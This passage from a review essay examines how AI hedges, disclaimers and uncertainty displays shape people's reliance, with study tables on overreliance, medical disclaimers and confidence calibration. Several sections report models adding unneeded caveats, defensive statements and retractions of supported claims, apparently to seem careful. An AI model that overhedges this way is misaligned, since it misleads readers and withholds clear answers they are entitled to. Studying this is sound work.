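| Wrong answers rejected | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| **Correct decisions** | **60** | **60** | **70** |

In the middle column, people accept ten fewer wrong answers but also reject ten more right answers, so they make no more correct decisions than before. A researcher who measured only overreliance would see just the first change and call the hedges a success.

A general loss of trust does more damage when the AI is usually right. If the AI got 80 of the 100 questions right and people accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers as in the first two columns, correct decisions would fall from 78 to 66. Many experiments use an AI that is wrong about half the time, so they understate the harm general distrust would do with a more accurate one.

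Final accuracy doesn't show how people reached their answers, so some researchers also record whether people open links or search the web. But people who show signs of doubt may still make a bad decision. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted false information in a chatbot's answers and recorded how 77 people used them in tasks such as planning a trip. Some of the people who relied on the chatbot too much hesitated, asked it a follow-up question and then adopted the false information anyway.

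### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some had no AI help, while others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. Some of these answers had no hedges, some had first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." and some had impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..."

People who saw first-person hedges were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The two wordings may still differ little, because one effect can be statistically significant and another not even when they are nearly the same size.

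The gain in accuracy is surprising because the researchers randomly chose which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no clue about whether an answer was wrong. People must have had some other way to tell. The answers included links to sources, so the hedges may have prompted people to read more carefully or look elsewhere.

Oba and Berger (2022), a marketing study cited by Kim and colleagues, found that first-person hedges such as "I feel like..." persuade people more than impersonal ones such as "It feels like..." This result and the apparently opposite one above both make sense if the first person makes the speaker's attitude more convincing. It would then strengthen both the belief expressed by "I feel like this will work" and the doubt expressed by "I'm not sure."

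The amount of uncertainty an AI expresses may also matter. Xu and colleagues (2025) had 156 people play Codenames, a game of guessing words from clues, with a simulated AI helper. Medium uncertainty led to more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than high or low uncertainty, regardless of how accurate the helper was. Wu and colleagues also found that medium confidence was the most persuasive for detailed answers. But an AI that expressed medium uncertainty about every answer wouldn't show users which ones to doubt.

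### Disclaimers, highlighting and hints

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three ways of making people more careful. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the contents of jars in two photographs. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers selected the advice so that about half of it was good and half was bad.

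One group saw the advice unchanged. A second saw the same disclaimer on every answer, reminding them to verify the information. A third saw red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned low probabilities. The fourth saw an argument or calculation that led toward the answer but left them to work out the last step.

The results below are for the logic questions and include only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

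| Version | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

People followed bad advice less often in all three altered versions. Highlighting and unstated answers also seemed to make them follow good advice less often, though those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of good to bad advice followed. The evidence for that improvement is weak, because the p-value was 0.04 and the researchers tested three interventions on several measures. The improvement also didn't recur in the jar task.

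Final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly between the groups. People got 36% right alone and 46% after seeing the advice. Rejecting bad advice often didn't help because their own answer was also wrong. Even if everyone had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the advice had it, accuracy would have reached only 62%.

In the jar task, the measured rate of reliance depended heavily on how reliance was defined. People relied on the advice in 80% of cases if any movement towards it counted, but in only 33% if they had to adopt it almost completely. Under the looser definition, leaving the last step of the calculation to the reader reduced reliance on bad advice from 85% to 57% and on good advice from 91% to 67%. It also took people much longer, and some may have decided that using the advice wasn't worth the effort of finishing the calculation.

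People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had made the right choice. On the logic questions, it rose more when they were wrong to follow or reject the advice than when they were right to. But among people who followed advice with the disclaimer, confidence rose less when the advice was bad.

### Does uncertainty make people check?

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a study in which 192 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions after seeing answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links in the answers or search Google before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and supporting or opposing arguments, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw each word shaded according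 to its token probability.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each argument | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the differences in final accuracy was statistically significant. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI significantly more often overall, and the increase was similar for right and wrong answers. Trust rose across all answers, the reverse of the middle column of the 100-question table, and decisions did not improve.

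The highlighting in Bo and colleagues' experiment also used token probabilities but seemed to have the opposite effect. Their participants had already chosen an answer, so they could keep it when words in the advice turned red. Villavicencio and colleagues chose questions that most people couldn't answer from memory. Shading only a few words dark may also have made the rest of an answer look reliable, although an unshaded word can be part of a false claim.

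The diagram made people less likely to check the AI's answers. People who saw it clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They also reported relying on the AI more. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer without consulting outside sources.

People who saw the diagram searched less than people who saw no uncertainty, but their searches were better targeted. They searched on 34% of questions when the AI was wrong and on only 16% when it was right. The 34% matches the overall search rate of people who saw no uncertainty, so most of the searches the diagram group skipped were probably for answers that didn't need checking. This pattern is less certain for links, because the paper reports search rates of 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones, which can't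 average to the 32% it reports overall.

The four groups' displays differed in the source and format of the uncertainty as well as its level of detail. The model stated the percentages for the whole answer and the arguments, the word shading came from token probabilities, and only one group saw a diagram. The experiment therefore compares four realistic displays but can't show how much of the difference between groups comes from the level of detail.

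People in experiments also know that researchers are watching them. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) instead studied real conversations from two collections, ShareChat and WildChat, using 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message. A language model labelled each reply as accepting the answer, checking it ("Are you sure?") or challenging it with a correction. About three-quarters of the pairs contained a checkable claim and a relevant reply. In 28.7% of these, the user checked or challenged the answer.

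The ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher after answers with uncertain wording than after other answers, once the researchers adjusted for factors such as topic, model and answer length. The ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. In conversations about technical problems, the checking ratio was 8% higher but the challenging ratio was 14% lower, perhaps because users asked how to test a doubtful diagnosis before rejecting it.

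These associations don't show that hedges caused the checking. Assistants may hedge more on difficult questions, which users might check anyway. The records don't include clicks or searches outside the conversation, so the "accepting" group includes people who checked elsewhere and found nothing wrong. One person reviewed samples of the model's labels and agreed with about nine in ten of the "checking" and "challenging" labels, but no one measured how many such replies the model missed.

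How often users checked answers varied more with the conversation than with the answer's wording. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, at least 71% of those replies contained a check or challenge. Biswas and Lin also predicted a user's next action slightly better from the opening topic, type of request and position in the conversation than from the features of the answer, though neither prediction was good.

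### When hedges land on right answers

Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random. The puzzle experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* instead compared perfectly placed hedges with ones based on a model's own uncertainty. In the puzzle, a person tells an AI which piece to place, and the AI reports what it has done. The 210 participants each read recorded exchanges with one version of the AI's messages and said whether they would accept each move or intervene, for example by undoing it or asking for an explanation.

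| Version | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Added description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A precise description helped even without a hedge, because people could compare the piece they asked for with the piece named in the AI's message. That comparison gave them a reason to reject a particular move, whereas "I'm not sure" gives only a general reason for caution.

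The researchers then added hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. People accepted the hedged moves 34% of the time, down from 59% with the description alone. They judged the moves about as well as people who saw the board. No real assistant could place hedges this accurately, because that would require identifying which of its moves were wrong.

For a more realistic version, the researchers had the AI assign a probability to each piece it might choose and added a hedge when the probabilities were widely spread. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong. Acceptance of the 13 right moves fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the wrong moves fell less, from 57% to 41%, and that drop could be due to chance. The researchers didn't test the larger drop separately, so its exact size is uncertain.

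The hedges' precision of 69% was only slightly better than the 64% or so expected from random hedges, since the AI was wrong on about 64% of the moves in the experiment. The AI's uncertainty on these moves had an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. The result therefore shows the effect of nearly random hedges, and hedges based on a better signal could work much better.

The high error rate also makes the harm from the AI's hedges look smaller. If a good decision means accepting a right move or not accepting a wrong one, going from the description alone to the AI's own hedges would reduce the share of good decisions only slightly, from about 56% to 54%. If the AI had been right 80% of the time and people had accepted the same shares of right and wrong moves, good decisions would have fallen from 71% to 58%.

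Participants judged recorded moves and couldn't see how the AI would respond, which may affect these figures. In a live puzzle, questioning a right move might take only a few seconds, while accepting a wrong one could cause errors in later steps.

### After a confident mistake

People also learn from experience whether to believe an AI's stated confidence. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a betting game of 60 questions. For each question, people saw an AI's answer with a confidence percentage, decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then found out whether they had won. The researchers invented the questions so that nobody could know or look up the answers.

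In the main experiment, one group saw answers with reliable confidence percentages throughout. Another saw ten answers with reliable percentages, then five wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more with reliable percentages. The confident mistakes lowered the average bet from 7 cents to 5. People who saw them also judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 89% in the other group.

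A third group saw five right answers given with only 10% to 40% confidence. Their bets fell less than those of people who had seen confident mistakes, but their earnings fell almost as much. After the misleading answers, they earned about 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 for the people who had seen confident mistakes and 5.2 for those who had seen only reliable percentages. In the Marvin game, by contrast, people recovered almost completely from unwarranted hedges, perhaps because they had only a few phrases to relearn.

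The researchers also varied the number of confident mistakes. Earnings in this table are from the 19th question onwards, and the other two columns cover the last 20 questions.

| Confident mistakes | Earnings | Average bet | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 188¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 193¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 158¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 147¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
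| 9 | 118¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

A single mistake had no clear effect on bets. People who had seen five mistakes eventually became almost as good at judging the AI as people who had seen none, but they still bet less. The everyday equivalent would be someone who can tell which answers are reliable but still double-checks them.

The game may exaggerate the harm of losing trust, because its reliable percentages were unusually informative and people lose less by ignoring a weaker signal. The AI gave right answers 45% to 85% confidence and wrong ones 20% to 55%, so every answer above 55% was right and every answer below 45% was wrong. This gives an AUROC of about 0.96, well above the usual range that Yona, Geva and Matias report for models.

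A 2022 study by Vodrahalli and co-authors found that people made better use of an AI whose confidence was deliberately miscalibrated. Dhuliawala and colleagues argue that this doesn't contradict their own results because the study didn't measure how trust changed over time. Exaggerated confidence might lead people to accept more good advice at first but trust the AI less once they notice its mistakes.

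### Numbers or words in AI advice

Experiments on AI advice have found that people respond to stated confidence, whether it is expressed in numbers or words. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. But their decisions were no better, because the cases that were difficult for the AI were also difficult for them. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and co-authors in which people did better at classifying opinions or answering questions when they saw an AI's numerical confidence.

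Wording without numbers can also affect reliance. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and co-authors (2022) in which people's reliance on a system called ShapeBot depended on whether it called itself "I" or "ShapeBot", and on whether it said it "thinks" or "knows".

These experiments used different tasks and didn't express the same level of confidence in both forms, so they can't show whether numbers or words lead to better decisions. People understand an official probability scale better when they see numbers, but understanding a percentage doesn't help if the percentage is wrong. Of the groups Villavicencio and colleagues tested, the one that saw a single percentage had the lowest final accuracy, although the difference could be due to chance.

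Seeing how accurate a system has been may influence people more than either form of stated uncertainty. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin, which found that stated confidence affected whether people believed a prediction was right, but that the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they followed it.

### Why the results conflict

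Kim and colleagues found that hedges improved accuracy on medical questions, while Villavicencio and colleagues found no improvement from three displays of uncertainty on similar questions. People could check sources in both experiments, so access to sources can't explain the difference by itself. The later experiment displayed the links and search panel prominently, and many people in every group said they checked because they knew AI makes mistakes. A reminder to check adds little if people already do. Checking also doesn't always work. One participant reported verifying answers carefully and being very confident in them, but got only half right.

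Whether a hedge should change a user's decision also depends on their alternatives. If a hedge lowers their confidence in an AI answer to 40%, they should still follow it on a five-option LSAT question where they would otherwise guess, because a guess has only a 20% chance of being right. On a yes-or-no question, they should choose the opposite answer, which is 60% likely to be right.

Expertise can give people a better alternative to relying on the AI. A doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis may know which test would settle it, while a patient may only be able to ask the AI again. Most of these experiments provide little evidence about experts because the researchers looked for tasks that people would find difficult. Villavicencio and colleagues excluded anyone with a medical job. Bo and colleagues used logic questions that required no specialist knowledge, but people still got most of them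 wrong on their own.

The effect of a hedge should also depend on what a mistake would cost. Suppose checking takes $2 worth of time and always finds the right answer. Checking is worthwhile if the probability that the AI is wrong times the cost of a wrong answer exceeds $2. The table shows what happens when a hedge lowers perceived confidence from 90% to 70%.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Expected loss at 90% | Expected loss at 70% | Worth checking? |
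|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.10 | $0.30 | No |
| $10 | $1 | $3 | Only after the hedge |
| $100 | $10 | $30 | Yes, with or without the hedge |

A hedge changes users' decisions only at moderate stakes. This fits the finding that participants often checked medical answers, but none of these experiments varied the stakes while keeping the questions the same. Participants also had little at stake. Bo and colleagues paid a bonus of at most 26 cents, and a wrong answer to a medical question in a study doesn't harm anyone's health.

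Asking participants to answer before they see the AI's advice can also change the result. Bo and colleagues point out that this makes people think about the question first, and that many real users will skip this step. Those users have no answer of their own to compare with the AI's reply, so they may rely on its wording more than the participants did.

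## What does too much hedging cost?

Unnecessary hedges make well-supported claims sound doubtful and make useful hedges harder to notice. The most direct evidence comes from 2026 tests of scientific writing, in which recent GPT models added many caveats that a careful reader didn't need. The model that added the most caveats also corrected some overstatements, so a developer who removed every qualification would lose those corrections too.

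### Kinds of unnecessary caution

| Kind | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge about the claim | I think the Corinth Canal opened in 1893. | How sure the model is of the date |
| Disclaimer | AI can make mistakes, so check important information. | The system or the topic |
| Reply to an objection nobody raised | The Corinth Canal opened in 1893, though this alone does not show that it was a success. | What a critic might say |

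Hedging a claim is excessive when the model has good grounds for it, and a disclaimer is excessive when it tells readers what they already know. Replying to an objection nobody raised is harder to recognise as a fault because the reply is usually true. For example, a model might give the date a canal opened and add that this doesn't show the canal succeeded. The addition is true, but it may make the reader wonder whether the canal failed.

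### When a warning is informative

Bayes' rule gives the effect that a warning should have on a reader's estimate:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning | right) / P(warning | wrong).

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and 80 are right. If it attaches warnings to 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, an answer with a warning still has an 80% chance of being right. If it instead attaches warnings to only 10% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, 18 answers carry a warning and 8 of those are right, so the chance falls to about 44%.

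The table shows how these policies would work on 1,000 hypothetical answers, 800 of which are correct. In the last row, the assistant keeps its selective warnings and adds identical ones to 60% of the remaining answers.

| Policy | Right answers with a warning | Wrong answers with a warning | Chance right with a warning | Chance right without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 720 | 180 | 80% | 80% |
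| Selective | 80 | 100 | 44% | 88% |
| Selective and routine | 512 | 160 | 76% | 88% |

The last row still includes all the selective warnings, but readers can't tell them from the routine ones. An answer with a warning is now probably right, whereas before it was more likely to be wrong.

The calculation assumes that the reader knows how often the assistant is right. A reader who thinks it never makes mistakes can learn from a routine disclaimer, but only the first time they see it.

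### Defensive writing in GPT models

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models add qualifications that their material doesn't support. The researchers took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that appeared online before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They asked eight GPT models and four models from other developers to revise the paragraphs, one at a time, to hold up under peer review.

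Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then compared every sentence with the original paragraph. It counted a sentence as an ungrounded qualification if the sentence stated what the results don't show, raised a doubt absent from the original, or limited a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them. The main score is the number of these sentences per 100 words. When the researchers planted test sentences in the paragraphs, DeepSeek caught 97% of the ungrounded qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the other sentences.

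DeepSeek also tracked the 482 claims in the original texts. A claim counted as softened if the rewrite made it more tentative or limited it to the tested settings, and as retracted if the rewrite presented it as not shown, false, or true only in a narrower form.

| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – |
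| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

GPT-6 Astra wrote about one ungrounded qualification every 106 words, compared with one every 2,500 for the authors. The researchers used high reasoning effort only from GPT-5.1 onwards, so GPT-4o differs from the later models in settings as well as version. But the change in settings can't explain most of the increase, because the score rose from 0.07 for GPT-5.1 to 0.94 for GPT-6 Astra with the same setting.

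In a second task, the models wrote new paragraphs from a list of a paper's methods and results. The prompt didn't mention review, and the models differed less. GPT-6 Astra still added the most qualifications when it analysed or discussed results, and every discussion paragraph it wrote had at least one.

### Which requests trigger it

The models added ungrounded qualifications when asked for a paragraph that would hold up under review, but not when asked to polish the text, even if the prompt said that the paper was going to a leading conference. Asking them to address the concerns a reviewer was likely to raise had the strongest effect of any single request, and it affected even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5. Asking them to maximise the paper's chance of acceptance had much less effect, so high stakes alone don't explain the behaviour.

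The mention of a reviewer doesn't either. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.61 when Liao and colleagues asked it only to make the paragraph scientifically accurate, compared with 0.77 for the peer-review request in the same round of tests. It scored 0.39 when they asked for each claim to be as strong as the evidence warranted. The model had only the paragraph, so it couldn't check most claims against the rest of the paper, and adding doubt may have been the easiest way to appear to have checked them.

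The effect was larger when models reviewed their own work and then revised it. After one round, GPT-6 Astra retracted 25% of the authors' claims and Claude Opus 5.5 retracted 1.2%. After three rounds, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length. Some growth was inevitable, because the prompt required the models to answer the review without adding new results.

### Corrections and redundant caveats

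GPT-6 Astra might have been right to back away from the papers' claims if they were overstated. To find out, two PhD students read the full papers and judged the rewrites it produced in response to the prompt about reviewers' concerns, without knowing which model had written them. They agreed that 18 of the changes were retractions. Eight of these concerned claims that both students found overstated or contradicted by the paper, and eight concerned explanations that the results neither confirmed nor refuted. None concerned a claim that both found supported. Both students considered 13 of the 18 retractions warranted and one unnecessary.

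Most of the retractions were therefore justified, though fewer than half corrected a claim that both students thought the evidence contradicted or only partly supported. Of the changes the students checked, DeepSeek had marked 46 as retractions, so the retraction rates in the table may be too high.

The added qualifications did worse. Of the 60 that the two students checked, they agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. Many were redundant because the authors had already limited the claim. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 24 of the 60, so these figures aren't rates for GPT-6 Astra alone.

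A few changes weakened claims that the evidence supported. One paper's readability scores confirmed that summaries in the journal *eLife* simplified their articles more than other summaries did. GPT-6 Astra wrote instead that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". This is true, but it would lead readers to think the paper had no good evidence on the question.

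### AI reviewers and human readers disagree

Liao and colleagues asked two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to review the rewrites. On a 10-point scale, GPT-6 Astra's rewrites to address reviewers' concerns scored 1.22 points higher overall than its polished versions. The researchers then had another model delete only the ungrounded qualifications from 144 rewrites by four models. The overall score fell by an average of 0.82 points and the soundness score by 1.12. The deletions also shortened the texts by about a fifth, and scores fell most where they removed the most words, so lost content may account for part of the drop.

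Four PhD students in computer science read GPT-6 Astra's versions of 20 paragraphs, and each saw only one version of any paragraph.

| Rating | Polished | Rewritten for reviewers' concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading (1–7) | 5.75 | 5.05 |
| Effort needed (1–7) | 2.55 | 3.60 |
| How certain the authors seem (1–5) | 4.35 | 3.38 |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 100% | 100% |

Four people can't represent readers in general, and the two versions differed in more than their caveats. Lower certainty is also an improvement where the authors had overstated a claim. But the AI reviewers rated the rewrites clearer than the polished versions, while the students found them harder to read. Training a model on such reviews could therefore make it add more caveats that people don't want. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite bias in an older reward model, which scored hedged answers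 far below plain ones.

### Telling the model to stop

*A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (Chang, 2026) tested whether instructions could stop over-defensive writing. GPT-6.1 Sol expanded 25 short business drafts into reports of about 500 words, and a DeepSeek model counted the defensive statements. For example, one draft set a target of cutting processing time from 14 days to five, and the report added a defensive statement that delivering the technology alone wouldn't show that the project had met its objectives.

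| Method | Defensive statements | Unsupported facts | Claims from the draft kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 59 | 2 | 80% |
| "Avoid defensive writing" | 7 | 51 | 78% |
| Separate reviewer, filter and writer | 2 | 0 | 93% |

The simple ban removed most defensive statements but led to about two more unsupported facts per report. The processing-time report suggests how this can happen. Under the ban, GPT-6.1 Sol replaced the needless denial with a claim that wasn't in the draft, that employee readiness was an essential part of the transition.

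In the third method, one copy of the model listed possible objections, a second chose those an ordinary reader would be likely to raise, and a third wrote the report after seeing only the chosen ones. The separation mattered because the writer tended to include objections it had seen. When Chang gave the writer every objection with the probability that a reader would raise it, and told it to ignore the unlikely ones, it still used one with a probability of 10%.

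A one-sentence instruction did about as well as the three-part method on two of the three measures. When the instruction said the model needn't consider doubts or claims missing from the draft, the model wrote one defensive statement and kept 96% of the draft's claims. The three-part method might still be better for drafts that need some clarification, because it allows useful objections.

No person checked any of these counts. It takes judgement to decide whether a sentence is defensive or a fact is unsupported, so the jump from 2 to 51 is better evidence that there was a side effect than of exactly how large it was.

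### The decline of medical disclaimers

Medical disclaimers became rarer in at least one large test. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 patient questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted statements that the model was not a medical professional or couldn't give medical advice. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

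The averages hide large differences between models. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and most of the 2024 average comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. The researchers also report a fall from 19.6% to 1.05% for questions about medical images. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model, had disclaimer rates of 26% to 69% across the three types of image. A simple average of the four 2025 models would be about 10%, so the decline for images was probably smaller than they report.

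Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so an answer could include instructions to go straight to hospital and still count as having none.

Other studies found many more disclaimers. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* used a similar definition and found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays. In *Assessing the Quality of AI Responses to Patient Concerns About Axial Spondyloarthritis*, all 42 answers from GPT-4.0 and DeepSeek R1 included a disclaimer. The prompt may explain much of the difference between studies. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* found cautionary statements, including reminders to see a professional, in 1.3% of GPT-4o's answers with one style of prompt and around 70% with another.

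Newer models haven't clearly continued the decline in disclaimers. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about low back pain, 82.8% of text answers had a disclaimer, including every text answer from ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Only 28% of answers about images had one, but each model received just five image questions.

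### Lost safety or lost noise?

Sharma and colleagues consider the decline in disclaimers a safety problem, because patients may mistake a fluent answer for one that a clinician has approved. Companies may gain from leaving disclaimers out. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, O'Donnell quotes the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who thinks removing them makes people worry less about false medical advice and use the tools more.

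One argument against putting a disclaimer on every medical answer is that it can't show which answers are wrong. Comparing models by their disclaimers can also mislead. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 ten invented eye emergencies, five times each. DeepSeek R1 stated more often that it couldn't give a diagnosis, but 38% of its answers were potentially harmful, compared with 50% for ChatGPT-4o. The difference in harm could be due to chance, but DeepSeek R1's extra disclaimers weren't a sign of worse advice.

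Disclaimers were somewhat informative in the study by Sharma and colleagues. Models included them more often for images that showed serious disease, and less accurate models included them more often than accurate ones. But a model hasn't necessarily misread an image that shows serious disease, and a patient using a single model can't benefit from a difference between models. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, worded to suit the seriousness of the case. Patients could then learn something about their risk from the wording of a disclaimer, but not from its presence.

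### Warning fatigue

Warning fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to a warning after seeing it many times. It is separate from the loss of information in the Bayes example, which would affect even a reader who always paid attention.

A constant warning can work at first. The disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested seemed to help people reject bad advice on logic questions, and they cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on incorrect guidance. But their own participants answered only four questions each. An assistant's regular users might see the same warning thousands of times, and the experiment was too short to show whether they would still act on it.

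Differences between languages provide some indirect evidence on whether people stop noticing frequent hedges. Rathi and colleagues found that the bilingual people they tested relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, perhaps because they had learned over the years to discount routine hedges in Japanese. But discounting a common hedge is reasonable, so the result doesn't show that people had stopped noticing the hedges. A better test of fatigue would track, over several months, how often the same users check answers that carry warnings.

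### Less complete answers

Telling a model to hedge can also make its answers less comprehensive. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked two small open models 40 questions that called for detailed explanations or advice. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to avoid definitive claims and use words such as "may" and "might". GPT-4o compared the answers and scored their comprehensiveness from 1 to 10. With the hedging instruction, scores fell by 26.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

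Hedging may not be the specific cause, because other instructions about style had similar effects.

| Added instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Use a professional tone | −12.6% | −20.2% |
| Leave out openers such as "Certainly!" | −17.6% | −40.4% |
| Use hedging language | −26.4% | −26.8% |
| Use no commas | −31.0% | −71.0% |

The researchers argue that training ties these models' detailed answers to a familiar style, so an unusual instruction leads them to give shorter answers. When the models could answer freely first and then rewrite the text without commas or without the word "the", the answers recovered much of their length. The researchers didn't try this two-step method with hedges. They also tested the hedging instruction only on these two models, and it required hedges everywhere, including on facts the models knew well. An instruction to hedge only when unsure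 might do less damage.

### When is extra caution worth it?

The case for caution is strongest where errors are harmful and hard for users to spot. Knebel and colleagues cite a survey of 1,145 people in Germany in which 16% said they had disregarded a doctor's advice in favour of an AI's. In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) classified real requests to chatbots and found that 37% of the requests for information concerned sensitive subjects such as health, money or law. They argue that answers should be safe by default for children, people with mental illness and others at particular risk, because a chatbot often can't tell who is asking.

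Ceron and colleagues' tests count guidance without suitable disclaimers and referrals as a failure. Three models from 2026 failed in this way 14% of the time on average, with a rate of 21% for questions that needed judgement and 7% for factual ones. A model could improve its score by adding a disclaimer to everything, but it might then do worse on a test like Liao and colleagues', which penalises caveats that the source doesn't support. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that other people might value users' autonomy more than protective disclaimers.

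Fear of liability gives companies a reason to add disclaimers even when they do little for the user. If a missing warning could lead to a lawsuit but an unnecessary one costs the company almost nothing, the company will tend to put warnings everywhere. Users then have to read them and work out which ones matter.

Vague wording can also be as misleading as overconfident wording. On average, people who took Kucharski's quiz interpreted "may happen" as a 42% chance. If a model has good grounds for 95% confidence that the canal opened on a certain date but says only that it "may" have, a reader who interprets the word that way will be 53 percentage points too doubtful. A flat statement that conveys 95% confidence when the evidence supports only 60% is off by 35 points.

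Too much doubt and too much confidence aren't always equally harmful. An AI system that is too confident about a drug dose could kill someone, which isn't a risk when it is too doubtful about a canal's opening date. But too much doubt can also be dangerous if it makes a patient delay urgent treatment. Someone with an alkali burn to the eye needs to start rinsing it immediately. In an earlier study by Knebel and colleagues, ChatGPT-3.5 sometimes left this advice out, and a disclaimer about the limits of AI would not have replaced it.

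## Can models be trained to state confidence accurately?

Training can make a model's stated confidence much more accurate on questions like those it was trained on. The improvement is often smaller on new subjects, and some methods also make the model answer more vaguely or less often. Most of the recent tests used benchmarks, or other models in place of human readers.

### Three possible targets

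Suppose a model gives the same date in 19 of 20 replies, but only 60% of such answers are right. Its user distrusts AI and always subtracts 15 percentage points from the confidence it states. Developers could train the model towards any of three targets, and each would require it to state a different confidence level.

| Target | What the model should say | What this user would believe |
|---|---|---|
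| Match its accuracy | 60% | 45% |
| Match its internal confidence | 95% | 80% |
| Give this user an accurate belief | 75% | 60% |

If the model said 95%, it would accurately report how consistently it gives this date, but the user would trust the date too much. Saying 75% would lead this user to trust the date the right amount but would mislead anyone who took the number literally.

The targets also require different data. To train a model to match its stated confidence to its accuracy, developers need questions with known answers. To match stated confidence to the model's internal confidence, they need only the model's own replies. To train for a reader's belief, they need known answers and a real or simulated reader.

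### Why a proper scoring rule works

A model can learn to match its accuracy if its training score is best when it states its true chance of being right. Call that chance q and the stated confidence p. Under the Brier score, the loss is (1 − p)² for a right answer and p² for a wrong one, so the expected loss is

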